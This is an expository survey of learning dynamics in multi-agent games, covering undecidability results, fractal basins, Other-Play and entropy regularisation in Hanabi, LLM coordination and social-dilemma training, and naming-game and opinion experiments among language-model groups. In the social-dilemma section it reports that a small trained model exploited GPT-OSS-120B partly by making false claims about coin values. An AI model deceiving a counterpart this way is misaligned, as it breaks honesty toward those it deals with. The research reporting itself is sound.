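The imitation takes place on a three-dimensional surface inside a ten-dimensional strategy space. The construction keeps the other dimensions constant, so a learner that starts slightly off the surface isn't drawn onto it. If the two players learn separately, volume conservation also prevents the butterfly from being an attractor, because the butterfly lies in the interior of the strategy space. So learners can follow the butterfly from carefully chosen starting points, but they don't converge to it from nearby ones.

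### A game that runs a computer program

A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer with an unlimited memory tape, and a universal Turing machine can run any program. The halting problem is to decide whether a given program will eventually stop, and no algorithm can solve it for every program.

Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras (2022), in *No-Regret Learning in Games is Turing Complete*, build a game in which the replicator dynamic simulates a universal Turing machine. They start from a 2021 result by Cardona, Miranda and Peralta-Salas, who found polynomials of degree 58 that do this by moving a point around a 17-dimensional sphere. Andrade and colleagues extend the motion to the surrounding 18-dimensional space, with an added term that pulls every state except the centre towards the sphere. They then shift the sphere so that all coordinates are positive, and turn products of variables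 into actions as before. The number of actions needed is at most

C(76, 18) + 1 ≈ 1.25 × 10¹⁷

where C(76, 18) counts the possible products of 18 variables up to degree 58. The payoff matrix could then have more than 10³⁴ entries, although Andrade and colleagues expect that a smaller game would do.

Each program and its input correspond to a starting strategy, and each possible output corresponds to a region of the strategy space. Learning enters the region exactly when the program stops with that output. An algorithm that could always decide whether learning ever enters a given region would solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists. If we keep running the learner, we will eventually see it enter the region if it ever does, but if it hasn't entered yet, there is no general rule for when to stop waiting.

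Andrade and colleagues prove that reaching a region is undecidable when the region represents a program's output, but they don't prove this for regions around equilibria. They also conclude that convergence to equilibrium is undecidable in general because it is a special case of reaching a region, but a special case of an undecidable problem can be decidable.

### Whether practical games resemble these constructions

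Size alone doesn't separate these constructions from practical games, because an agent that chooses between two actions in each of 57 situations already has about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ pure strategies. The more important difference is that the Turing-machine game needs a precise pattern of payoffs designed to carry out a computation. An ordinary training task is unlikely to have such a pattern by accident, though no theorem rules it out.

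The proof also doesn't apply to learners with persistent noise. The simulated machine's tape can grow without limit, but the state must store all of it in 18 numbers that stay within fixed bounds, so random errors of any fixed size would eventually destroy part of the tape.

The proof also requires continuous time. With multiplicative weights, the bound on the error relative to the replicator dynamic grows exponentially with the number of updates. Andrade and colleagues show that the algorithm can simulate any Turing machine for a fixed number of steps if the algorithm's step size is small enough. Whether it can do so for an unlimited number of steps remains open.

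Real training runs on computers with finite memory, so its long-run behaviour is decidable in principle. With fixed settings, the full state of the program, including its random-number generator, must eventually repeat. But a thousand weights of 32 bits each have 2³²⁰⁰⁰ possible values, so waiting for a repeat is infeasible. In practice, for some games there may be no way to forecast the outcome with much less computation than the training itself takes.

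### Fractal basin boundaries

Individual runs can be hard to predict even in small games if the boundary between two basins is fractal. A fractal boundary has detail at every scale, and starting states that lead to different attractors are finely mixed around it. Such boundaries can form when learners move chaotically for a while before they settle. In the two-learner Stag Hunt, by contrast, the boundary is a smooth curve, so a small error in the starting state changes the outcome only near that curve.

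Suppose we know the starting state to within a distance ε. A start is uncertain if another start within that distance leads to a different attractor. For small ε, the uncertain share of starts is typically

f(ε) ≈ Cεᵅ

where C is a constant and α is the uncertainty exponent. This exponent equals the dimension of the state space minus the dimension of the boundary. For a smooth boundary α is 1, so halving the error halves the uncertain share. If α is 0.1, halving the uncertain share requires an error 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times smaller. For example, if 40% of starts are uncertain at ε = 0.01, then reducing ε to 10⁻¹⁶, roughly the limit of standard double-precision arithmetic, still leaves 1.6% uncertain.

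A designer can estimate α by simulating pairs of starts a distance ε apart, counting how often the two end at different attractors, and measuring how quickly that share falls as ε shrinks. If α is close to zero, measuring the initial policies more precisely will hardly improve the forecast for a single run. The probability of each outcome is much easier to estimate. With 10,000 random starts, the estimate is usually within one percentage point of the true value, regardless of the boundary's shape.

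### What these results leave predictable

Some games can still have exact answers despite an impossibility theorem about all games. In potential games without ties and in zero-sum games, for example, the preference graph exactly determines the replicator dynamic's attractors.

Learning can be predictable even when it doesn't reach a Nash equilibrium. Biggar and Papadimitriou treat this failure as a weakness in using Nash equilibrium to forecast learning, and take the attractors as the outcomes to predict. In Shapley's game, learners that follow the six-profile cycle never settle at the Nash equilibrium, but we can predict the order in which they visit the profiles and how quickly the time they spend at each one grows.

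Biggar and colleagues conjecture that one polynomial-time algorithm can describe the replicator dynamic's attractors in every game, and that another can find which attractor the dynamic reaches from any given starting point. Both conjectures are open, and they could be true despite the undecidability result, because an attractor may be very large. In the four games of Abbadi and colleagues that share a preference graph, for example, the attractor is the whole strategy space, so identifying it doesn't tell us which face the learners will end up on.

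Designers can also ask whether a learner will enter a region within a fixed period, such as 10,000 updates. This question is decidable even when it is undecidable whether the learner will ever enter the region. If designers know the starting state, the algorithm and its random seed, they can answer it by simulating those updates exactly, which takes as much computation as a full training run.

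## Attractors in trained neural-network agents

A neural-network agent has no single adjustable number for its probability of hunting stag, because all its weights together determine what it does in every situation. Two networks can therefore have different basins in the same game, even if they start with the same policy and follow the same learning rule.

### The same game with different weights

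Suppose a single learner trains in self-play on two Stag Hunts and plays them equally often. Two stag hunters earn 4 each in both games, but hare pays 3 in the forest and only 1 in the meadow. Let x₁ and x₂ be the learner's probabilities of hunting stag in the forest and in the meadow. If it stores these two numbers in a table and follows the slope of its own payoff, then

dx₁/dt = 4x₁ − 3
dx₂/dt = 4x₂ − 1

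The separatrices are at 0.75 and 0.25. If both probabilities start at 0.65, the learner ends up hunting hare in the forest and stag in the meadow.

Now replace the table with a tiny network that has three weights, where x₁ = w + u₁ and x₂ = w + u₂. The network can produce exactly the same policies as the table, but the weight w affects both games. Following the slope for all three weights gives

dx₁/dt = 2(4x₁ − 3) + (4x₂ − 1)
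dx₂/dt = (4x₁ − 3) + 2(4x₂ − 1)

From the same start at 0.65, x₁ now rises at a rate of 0.8 because learning in the meadow carries over to the forest. It passes 0.75 before x₂ reaches 1, so the learner ends up hunting stag in both places. This carry-over changes the basin of attraction even though the payoffs and starting policy are the same.

The network also has many ways to represent each policy. Adding 0.1 to w and subtracting 0.1 from both u₁ and u₂ leaves its behaviour unchanged, so hunting stag in both places corresponds to a line of weights. Learning doesn't undo a nudge along this line, so the attractor is the whole line rather than any single point on it. In a large network, such a set can have many dimensions, so researchers have to compare behaviour as well as weights to tell whether two runs reached the same outcome.

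A randomly initialised network usually starts out choosing all its actions about equally often. Pretraining changes this starting point, but it changes the outcome only if the new starting point is in a different basin of attraction. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, mutual defection is the only attractor, so starting with cooperative agents can only delay defection.

### Measuring a run from its weights

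Rudd-Jones and colleagues applied their agent-level approach to the prisoner's dilemma, Matching Pennies, the Stag Hunt and Chicken, a game in which each player wants the other to give way but both do badly if neither does. They also used Simple Spread, in which three agents must each cover a different landmark without colliding. They trained agents with tabular Q-learning, policy gradient and independent deep Q-networks (IDQN), in which each agent uses its own neural network to estimate the value of its actions.

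In the matrix games, the first two algorithms approximately followed the replicator dynamic when their learning rates were small. IDQN often ended where the replicator dynamic predicts, but its cycles in Matching Pennies expanded, as the theory of discrete steps predicts. In Chicken, it drifted towards defection, meaning that neither player gives way.

To describe where the IDQN runs settled, Rudd-Jones and colleagues discarded the early part of each run and measured the rest in four ways. They computed the largest Lyapunov exponent and the spread of the parameters' long-run (invariant) distribution, which is small at a fixed point. The correlation dimension is near 0 for a fixed point and near 1 for a loop. A recurrence plot marks every pair of times at which the parameters were nearly the same, so a regular cycle appears as evenly spaced diagonal lines. The averages over eight random seeds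 were:

| Game | Spread | Largest Lyapunov exponent | Correlation dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.10 | about 0 | 0.44 |
| Matching Pennies | 2.35 | 0.039 | 1.15 |
| Stag Hunt | 0.55 | about 0 | 0.63 |
| Chicken | 0.12 | about 0 | 0.76 |
| Simple Spread | 0.96 | about 0 | 0.44 |

Only Matching Pennies clearly cycles. Its positive Lyapunov exponent (0.039) would normally suggest chaos, but the recurrence plot shows a fairly regular loop. Training noise also pushes nearby paths apart, so this exponent can't distinguish a noisy loop from chaos.

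In Matching Pennies with a discount factor of 0.99 and 5% random actions at the end of training, the recurrence plot shows a clear loop. Lowering the discount factor to 0.5 makes the loop noisier, and also raising the share of random actions to 40% leaves almost no structure. An erratic learning curve can therefore reflect either a cycle or mostly noise. The replicator dynamic includes neither the discount factor nor the share of random actions, so it could not have predicted this change.

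The measurements don't explain why runs with identical settings end in different places. In the prisoner's dilemma, IDQN agents that took random actions a fixed share of the time ended at one of two points in parameter space, although the game has only one Nash equilibrium. The parameters were not action probabilities, so the two points may represent the same behaviour.

All four measurements require a finished run, so they diagnosed outcomes and did not predict them.

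### Conventions that separate runs don't share

Cross-play compares separate training runs by having their agents play together. If the agents score as well as they do with their own training partners, the runs have reached compatible strategies. If they score much worse, training probably has several attractors.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game of ten levers. Two players earn 1 each if they pick the same one of nine levers, 0.9 each if they both pick the tenth, and nothing otherwise. Each of the ten matching choices is a strict Nash equilibrium, and every mismatch has an arrow leading to a match, so the replicator dynamic has exactly ten attractors. If the starting policies don't favour any of the nine better levers, training is equally likely to reach each of them. Agents from two separate runs then pick the same lever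 at most one time in nine, for an average score of about 0.11. In the experiment, self-play agents earned 1 with their training partners but failed to coordinate with agents from other runs.

Picking one of the nine levers is a symmetry-breaking convention. Relabelling those levers leaves the game unchanged but changes the convention. Other-Play removes the advantage of such conventions by training each agent with a randomly relabelled copy of its partner. If J is the average score, π₁ and π₂ are the two players' policies and φ is a relabelling, Other-Play maximises the average of

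J(π₁, φ(π₂))

over all relabellings that leave the game unchanged. An agent that favours one of the nine levers now matches its partner only one time in nine. The tenth lever has no equivalent, so relabelling doesn't affect it, and two agents that pick it always earn 0.9. Other-Play therefore favours the one lever that self-play avoids.

The main test was Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players see each other's cards but not their own, and they spend limited hints to reveal the colour or rank of a partner's cards. The five colours can be relabelled in 120 ways, so a convention that gives every colour its own meaning has up to 120 equally good versions. Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each method, using four network designs and three seeds. They started from SAD, then the strongest learning method for the game, and added Other-Play, an auxiliary task of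 predicting which of the agent's own cards were playable, or both:

| Method | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

In one pair of SAD agents, the first hinted a certain colour to tell its partner to discard a card, and the second took it as a signal to play a different card. Symmetry arguments predict this kind of confusion, but not how many points the agents lose or the effect of network design. With Other-Play alone, the simplest networks coordinated almost perfectly, while larger ones developed different strategies.

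A low cross-play score doesn't prove that agents reached separate attractors, because an unfamiliar partner can also lead an agent into situations that didn't occur in its training. Cross-play scores were still useful for predicting how well the agents would play with people. Twenty people from a board game club averaged 15.75 points with the best Other-Play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent.

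Other-Play produces some of the remaining conventions more readily than others. According to *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022), Other-Play agents tend to use rank hints to mean that a card is safe to play. It was difficult to get agents to learn an equivalent colour convention until the experimenters added a reward of 0.25 for each colour hint.

### Enough exploration leaves one convention

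An entropy bonus, which rewards agents for keeping their choices random, can also remove incompatible conventions without anyone listing the game's symmetries. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) prove in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* that, in cooperative games with a large enough bonus weight α, learning has only one rest point and reaches it from every start. There, each action's probability is proportional to exp(Q/α), where Q is the action's average return. Boltzmann Q-learning has the same kind of rest point, with its temperature in place of α, and we saw it lose all but one attractor as the temperature rose.

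In one of the paper's examples, two players each choose A, B or C. They each earn 2 if they both choose A or both choose B, −2 if one chooses A and the other B, and 1 if either chooses C. At the rest point where A and B are equally likely, each has probability p. If A becomes more likely than B by a small amount 2d, A's payoff exceeds B's by 8d, and the entropy bonus counteracts this with a strength of 2αd/p. This rest point is therefore stable only if α > 4p. Setting α = 4p in the rest-point condition p/(1 − 2p) = exp(−2p/α) gives p = 0.274 and a critical α of 1.10. In the experiment, the agents stopped forming incompatible conventions at an α between 1.0 and 1.2.

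The same effect appeared with neural networks in Hanabi. Forkel and colleagues trained agents with independent PPO, a standard policy-gradient method, and after training had each agent always take its most likely action. In the two-player game, increasing α from 0.01 to 0.05 raised the cross-play score from 15.45 to 24.45, while the self-play score barely changed (24.51 to 24.48). With three players, the same change raised the cross-play score from 3.57 to 24.28.

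This is one of the clearest cases in which theory developed for small games predicted how neural networks would behave. However, the proof assumes that the policy is a table of probabilities trained with exact gradients, and Forkel and colleagues withdrew an earlier claim that it also covered noisy updates. The theory also doesn't give the critical α for a network. In Hanabi, networks without memory needed a much larger α than networks with memory. In Yokai, another cooperative game, agents became compatible only when α was too large for them to learn effectively.

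### Language models with no shared training

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models, which can reason about a partner they have never met, avoid this problem. The models' weights stayed fixed, so this was not a test of joint training.

In the simplest task, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob tries to guess which. Alice can signal without penalty by leaving a light on or off, show Bob the animal for a penalty of 5, or end the game for a reward of 1. The pair receives 10 for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one, and Bob can decline to guess for a reward of 0.5. The light being on could mean either animal. If two independent players are equally likely to use each meaning, signalling and guessing gives them an average reward of 0, while showing the animal gives them 5.

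Gemini 3 Pro consistently turned the light on for a cat, which worked when its partner was another copy of itself. In one game with GPT-5.2, however, its partner took the light to mean a dog, and each model described its own reading as natural. GPT-5.2, playing as Alice, showed the animal about 75% of the time. When Hayler and colleagues told it that its partner was an identical copy, that rate fell to about 5%, and it turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, which gave Bob no information. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, found the safe strategy. Newer models were not reliably better, since GPT-5.6 Sol showed the animal far less often than GPT-5.2.

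The symmetry argument predicts the two incompatible conventions, but it treats the names of actions as irrelevant, and language models respond to names. When asked to write a program for both players, some models matched the words that come first alphabetically. They paired "cat" with "on" because they wrongly assumed that "on" comes before "off". Others read "off" and "on" as 0 and 1 and paired "cat" with "off". The alphabetical rule also depends on the language, because in German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

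A shared instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions reduced failures in six of nine small tasks for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. It also discouraged the models from forming useful conventions during play. Forkel and colleagues found a similar limit when they trained small agents on a version of the cat-and-dog game. High entropy led Alice to show the animal when the penalty for doing so was 3, but when the penalty was 8, she ended the game for a reward of 1.

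### Training language models in social dilemmas

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth et al., 2025) examines whether language models that start out cooperative stay that way when they train together in social dilemmas, games in which each player can gain at the expense of the group. The experiments use models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families and a multi-agent version of GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method for language models. This version compares each model's return with the average return from other games that began with the same random seed, then makes the choices that led to better returns more likely.

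The games were an iterated prisoner's dilemma with neutral action names, a negotiation over several kinds of item, and Trust-and-Split, a negotiation in which the models also exchange messages. In Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins each round. One values each coin at 10 and the other at 1, and neither initially knows which role it has. After the messages, each claims a number of coins. If the claims total more than ten, the coins are divided in proportion to them.

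Within a single round, claiming all ten coins is never worse than claiming fewer, whatever the other player does. If both players claim all ten, each gets five coins, worth 27.5 on average. Each would average 50 if all the coins went to the player who valued them more. Training led to the greedy outcome in all three games for every model family. In Trust-and-Split, the trained Qwen agents honestly told each other which hands they held but still claimed all the coins, and they averaged exactly 27.5.

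In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, all the models began with higher rewards than greedy play would give, but cooperation did not last, possibly because their initial policies cooperated without punishing defection reliably enough, so defecting earned more reward. In a separate test, a small trained model learned to exploit a fixed copy of the much larger GPT-OSS-120B, partly by making false claims about who valued the coins more.

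Piche and colleagues then used Advantage Alignment, a form of opponent shaping. Let A¹ and A² be the two agents' advantages, meaning how much better than expected each did after a choice. The first agent weights its choice at time t by

A¹ₜ + βγA²ₜ Σₖ γᵗ⁻ᵏA¹ₖ

where γ is the discount factor, β sets the strength of the correction and the sum runs over earlier times k. If the first agent has recently done well, the extra term reinforces choices that help the second. If it has done badly, the term reinforces choices that hurt the second. The result resembles tit-for-tat.

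With Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and eight random seeds, agents trained this way averaged 41.6 with each other in Trust-and-Split. Against greedy agents, they averaged 26.2 and their opponents 30.0. Agents that were each rewarded for the pair's total return averaged 49.9 with each other, but only 17.5 against greedy agents, which averaged 50.6.

Two of the eight Advantage Alignment seeds still became greedy. When Piche and colleagues removed the extra term, all three seeds became greedy in every game, even though the agents also trained against older versions of themselves. A second model family, Olmo, failed to train with the settings chosen for Qwen.

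The theory of small games had predicted much of this. It identifies greedy play as a stable outcome and gives the exact score that greedy play earns in Trust-and-Split. Opponent shaping had also made cooperation more common in a small iterated prisoner's dilemma. But none of these calculations predicts that six of eight language-model runs would become cooperative.

### Training against varied partners

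*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google's Paradigms of Intelligence team, produced cooperation without an explicit opponent-shaping term. The agents were small recurrent networks with 128 hidden units, although VentureBeat described them as language models. They were trained on a 100-round iterated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players score 1 if they cooperate and 0 if they defect, while a lone defector scores 2 and a lone cooperator scores −1.

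Each learning agent played half its games against another learner and half against a fixed strategy drawn at random. A fixed strategy has five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The learner could see the full history of the current game, but not what kind of partner it had.

The random partners don't reward cooperation on average, because the average partner is equally likely to cooperate after any outcome. Suppose, for simplicity, that a partner cooperates with probability a after the learner cooperates and b after it defects. Cooperating lowers the learner's payoff by 1 now and raises its expected payoff in the next round by 2(a − b), so it is worthwhile only if a − b is greater than 1/2. If a and b are uniformly random, this is true of one partner in eight. The learner therefore has to identify its partner's type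 and adapt during the game.

Weis and colleagues tested an actor-critic method called A2C and a new method, Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI), which looks ahead using a learned model of the game. Across ten seeds, both converged to cooperation between learners. In one control, the agents received before each game either their fixed partner's strategy or a signal that the partner was another learner. In another, they trained only against other learners. Both controls ended in mutual defection. The first is more informative about the mechanism because it kept the same partners and removed only the need to identify them. The second also changed PPI's pretraining data, so the absence of fixed partners may not be the only cause of PPI's defection.

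They then tested the proposed mechanism in stages. An agent trained only on random fixed strategies learned to adapt to its partner within a game. They froze this agent's weights and trained a new agent against it, which learned to exploit the adaptation by steering the first agent into cooperating more than was fair. Finally, they trained two of these exploiting agents against each other. With PPI, each agent's attempts to influence the other led both to cooperate. With A2C, the agents moved towards cooperation at first, but some of the five seeds later fell back to defection.

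This was a successful qualitative forecast. Earlier work by Meulemans and colleagues on agents that account for each other's learning had suggested that mutual exploitation could turn into cooperation, and the new study tested each step. But nobody calculated the basin of attraction in advance, and the study didn't vary the share of fixed partners, so it doesn't show how much variety is enough.

Meulemans, who also worked on the new study, told VentureBeat that developers could reproduce these dynamics with GRPO, but the paper didn't test that. In Piche and colleagues' language-model experiments, training with GRPO against older versions of the same agent didn't prevent greedy play. Those older versions probably behaved much more alike than randomly drawn strategies, so it is unclear whether more varied partners would change the outcome.

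## Attractors in groups of language models with fixed weights

Groups of language models with fixed weights can settle into attractors of interaction, which are stable patterns in their memories, opinions or conversation. Studying these takes much less compute than studying attractors of training because the experiments need no weight updates. The results apply to training only if something from the interaction changes the weights, for example if a developer trains a model on the transcripts.

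### Naming games

A naming game tests whether a group can agree on a word when every word is equally good. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, ran the game with groups of 24 copies of the same language model. At each step, two randomly chosen agents each pick one of ten letters. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they differ. Each agent sees only its own last five interactions, and its prompt doesn't mention a group.

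The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Llama. In every case, the whole group came to use the same letter. All except Llama 2, the oldest model, reached agreement within 15 population rounds, a unit of time that grows with the size of the group. Groups also reached agreement when they had 200 agents and when they chose from pools of 26 letters.

Groups settled on some letters much more often than others. When the whole alphabet was available, they chose A because individual agents strongly preferred it. But groups could also favour a letter that individuals did not. With only Q and M available, Llama 3.1 agents with empty memories chose M 50.8% of the time, statistically indistinguishable from an even split. By their third interaction, they chose M 56.3% of the time.

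Ashery and colleagues traced this collective bias to how the agents respond to their memories. An agent that played M while its partner played Q, then played Q while its partner played M, chose M next 84.8% of the time. When the letters in this history were swapped, the agent chose Q only 45.1% of the time. Agents therefore encounter M more often as the game goes on, which makes them more likely to choose it, until the group settles on M.

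To test how stable a convention is, the experimenters added committed agents that always used the other letter. The threshold for converting the rest of the group ranged from 2% of the population (one agent in 48) with Llama 3 to 67% with Llama 2. Letters that groups rarely chose on their own were easier to overturn. For most models, the test lasted 30 population rounds, so a smaller committed group might succeed with more time. Committed agents permanently change the conditions for everyone else, so crossing the threshold resembles a bifurcation more than the chance escapes described by stochastic stability. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned their weaker convention without any committed agents, which suggests that it was not an attractor.

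### Predicting a group from single agents

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, predicted the outcome of a two-word game from the responses of single agents. An agent that remembers up to five interactions has 1 + 4 + 4² + 4³ + 4⁴ + 4⁵ = 1,365 possible memories. For each memory, they extracted the probability that the model would choose each word. These probabilities fully describe how an agent behaves in the game, so they could simulate groups of thousands without running the model again. In smaller groups, the simulations agreed closely with games between language models.

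They also derived the mean-field limit, the deterministic behaviour that a very large group approaches. If xₖ is the share of agents with memory k, then

dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢxⱼPₖ(i, j)

where Pₖ(i, j) is the probability that an agent with memory i has memory k after meeting an agent with memory j. The first term counts agents that leave memory k, and the sum counts agents that arrive there.

We can solve the equation by hand if agents remember only one interaction. Suppose they always repeat a word that matched. After a mismatch, an agent that said M says it again with probability a, and an agent that said Q switches to M with probability b. If x is the share of agents about to say M, the equation becomes

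dx/dt = x(1 − x)(a + b − 1)

If the agents treat the two letters alike, a + b = 1 and x doesn't change. If a + b is even slightly above 1, M takes over from any mixed start. Ashery and colleagues measured a = 0.005 and b = 0.951 for Llama 3.1 after one interaction. The sum is below 1, so the group would drift towards Q. With a memory of five interactions, however, Llama 3.1 groups favour M, so the length of the memory can determine which convention the group adopts.

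In the full model, each state in which all agents remember only the same word is a fixed point. Flint and colleagues found that one or both of these states are stable for most combinations of language model and word pair. Every group starts with empty memories, so when both states are stable, the mean-field equation always predicts the word whose basin of attraction contains that starting point. In a small group, a few chance matches early on can push the state into the other basin.

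GPT-4o, for example, had no initial preference between "White" and "African", but its groups favoured "African" more strongly as they grew:

| Group size | Groups that settled on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% (rounded) |

The critical size is the group size above which every group that reaches agreement chooses the same word. It was two for Llama 3.1 choosing between "short" and "tall", but about 10,000 for Qwen choosing between "Black" and "White". The exact figure depends on the number of simulations, because an outcome with a probability of one in 10,000 will usually not appear in 1,000 runs.

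Interaction can reverse a model's preference. A single Llama 3.1 agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay". A model's first choice is therefore not enough to predict what a group will choose, although its responses to all 1,365 memories are. The equations also explain why large Llama groups never agreed on either "less" or "more". Both consensus states are unstable, so the group keeps using a mixture of the two words.

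The method works best for small games. With ten words and the same memory length, the table would need about ten billion entries. Flint and colleagues also assumed that all agents use the same model and that any two agents can meet.

### Whether the models already know the game

Language models' training data probably includes material on coordination games. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that the models may therefore be reproducing published results. They gave 14 models the naming-game prompt and asked what it resembled, what to do after a success and how the game would end. Most models identified a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice. Fewer predicted that play would converge on a single choice. Barrie and Törnberg also object that the simulation code has agents keep only the last word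 that matched, which makes agreement easier.

In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, the original experimenters, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), report asking several models whether the prompt described a single opponent or a whole population. Every response described a single opponent. If agents kept the first word that worked with one partner, different pairs would keep different words and the group would never agree. The experimenters add that a model can't work out from knowledge of coordination games which of two equivalent words should win.

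They also argue that a model following the known best strategy would keep an established convention, so a committed minority could not overturn it. This is less convincing, because an agent that understands coordination games would also switch once enough of its partners used the other word. They defend the rule about matched words as a standard part of the naming game. Flint and colleagues answer the objection to this rule more directly with later simulations, in which agents drop only the oldest interaction when their memory is full and most groups still reach agreement.

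A forecast based on a model's measured responses doesn't depend on where those responses came from. Leakage matters more when someone applies the results to a new task, because a model that recognises the naming game may behave differently in a task it doesn't recognise.

### A physical model of changing opinions

In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) studied about 10,000 groups whose agents exchanged written arguments, rather than single words as in a naming game. The groups usually had 32 agents and ran for eight rounds. Each group considered either a maths problem with two possible answers or a political statement to agree or disagree with. Each agent had a profile describing a person for the political statements, and had seen the solution to a different problem for the maths problems. Agents exchanged messages over a fixed network in which each connection was labelled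 friendly or unfriendly.

They modelled the opinions with a version of the Ising model, which physicists use to describe how neighbouring atoms in a magnet align. Agent i's opinion is +1 or −1, and the probability that its next opinion is +1 is

P(sᵢ = +1) = σ(aFᵢ + bUᵢ + gᵢ)

Here Fᵢ is the sum of the current opinions of agent i's friendly neighbours, Uᵢ is the same sum for its unfriendly ones, and gᵢ is the agent's own leaning. The function σ(h) = 1/(1 + exp(−h)) turns the total into a probability, as in a Boltzmann choice between two actions. El and colleagues estimated a and b from recorded opinion changes and fitted a formula that calculates gᵢ from numerical representations of the question and the agent's profile.

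The fitted weight a was between 0.99 and 3.03, while b never exceeded 0.73 and was clearly negative in only one of the eight combinations of model and question type. Agents therefore followed their friendly neighbours but rarely moved away from unfriendly ones, which favours consensus over a split into two opposing camps.

Because agents seldom change their minds, a rule that always predicts no change would have high ordinary accuracy. El and colleagues instead averaged the accuracy over four equally weighted cases: changes to +1, changes to −1, and no change at either opinion. Always predicting no change then scores 50% for the next round. For GPT-4o-mini, on questions and random networks that they had not used for fitting, the scores were:

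| Prediction rule | Political, next round | Political, all rounds | Maths, next round | Maths, all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 50.0% | 64.0% | 50.0% | 55.0% |
| Agent's own leaning only | 48.9% | 48.9% | 49.3% | 49.3% |
| Leaning and group average | 59.2% | 57.2% | 65.3% | 55.5% |
| Fitted Ising-type rule | 86.3% | 77.2% | 85.0% | 65.9% |

The forecasts in the "all rounds" columns use only the initial opinions and run the rule for eight rounds, so errors build up. The method also looks better with GPT-4o-mini than with Gemma or Llama. For maths questions over all rounds, the fitted rule beat the group-average rule by only 0.1 percentage points with Gemma and 0.3 with Llama, so knowing the network added almost nothing to the longer forecast for those two models.

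El and colleagues then tested the GPT-4o-mini rule on kinds of network not in the fitting data, including square and triangular grids. Its accuracy was 85% to 98% for the next round and 60% to 89% over all rounds. The 60% score was for maths questions on a triangular grid.

The rule predicted the mix of outcomes across many groups much better than it predicted the outcomes of individual groups. The predicted share of each kind of outcome, such as a lasting majority or a change of majority, was off by about three percentage points on average for maths and five for politics. Four runs with the same agents, question and network often ended differently, so no rule that uses only this information could have predicted them all.

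El and colleagues also added a temperature to the fitted rule to control how random the simulated opinions were. The average opinion stayed near zero above a critical temperature, while groups settled into consensus or opposing camps below it. The fitted rules all lay below their critical temperatures, which explains why agents' opinions became firmer over the rounds. However, the researchers varied this temperature only in the simulation, so the language models might not change behaviour at the same point.

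The rule reduces every opinion to +1 or −1 and ignores what the messages say, so it gives a persuasive argument the same weight as a poor one from the same neighbour. In an extended version of the rule, neighbours with correct maths answers had more influence, which helps explain why groups tended to become more accurate. On political statements, three of the four models drifted to the right.

Those four models were all small. In a further test, groups of 64 agents, half GPT-5.6 Sol and half DeepSeek-V4-Flash, were about as predictable. The rule predicted the next round with 81.9% accuracy on political statements and 80.0% on maths. The form of the rule therefore extends beyond small models, but estimating its weights still requires recorded conversations between agents.

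### Where conversations end up

Open-ended conversations can drift towards recurring themes even though they have no fixed list of possible outcomes. Anthropic reported in 2025 that when copies of Claude Opus 4 talked to each other, they repeatedly moved from philosophy to expressions of gratitude and then to symbolic messages, a pattern it called "spiritual bliss". *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) mentions one proposed explanation, that each copy returns a slightly stronger version of its partner's tendencies.

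Ko and Geiping looked for similar end states in 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, using seven models in their main comparisons. Each model debated a copy of itself, and many also debated other models, with one side supporting a position and the other opposing it. Ko and Geiping converted every message into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning, subtracted the average for its topic, and then compared the final messages.

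When models debated copies of themselves, the debates opened similarly but ended in different regions depending on the model. Ko and Geiping measured this separation by taking the average squared distance between one model's endpoints and those of the nearest other model, then dividing it by the spread of the first model's endpoints. They treat a score above 1 as a sign of separation, and the scores ran from 1.50 to 4.08. But the score is always at least 1, because the average squared distance between two sets of points includes the spread of both sets, so two sets with the same centre and equal spread would score 2.

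Repeating the debates gave better evidence. Selected models ended in similar regions with three random seeds, and different models still ended in different regions when both sides had neutral roles. These results support the idea that the region where a debate ends depends on the model. They don't show that the regions are attractors in the strict sense, because nobody disturbed a settled conversation to see whether it would return.

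When two different models debated, their final messages were on average 23.6% closer together than when each debated its own copy. Ko and Geiping also measured how far each model moved towards its partner's usual endpoint, where 0 means no movement and 1 means all the way. The scores ranged from 0.27 for Claude Haiku to 0.67 for GPT-4.1 nano, but they partly reflect random variation between runs. Even a model that ignored its partner would tend to score above 0, because if it happened to reach an unusual endpoint with its own copy, an ordinary endpoint with its partner would look like movement towards the partner.

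The models' style is separate evidence of unequal influence. Claude Haiku often commented on the conversation itself, and its partners did so more when talking with Haiku than with copies of themselves. However, much of the movement was not towards either model's usual endpoint, so those endpoints alone are not enough to predict where a mixed conversation will end.

### Memory, networks and descriptions

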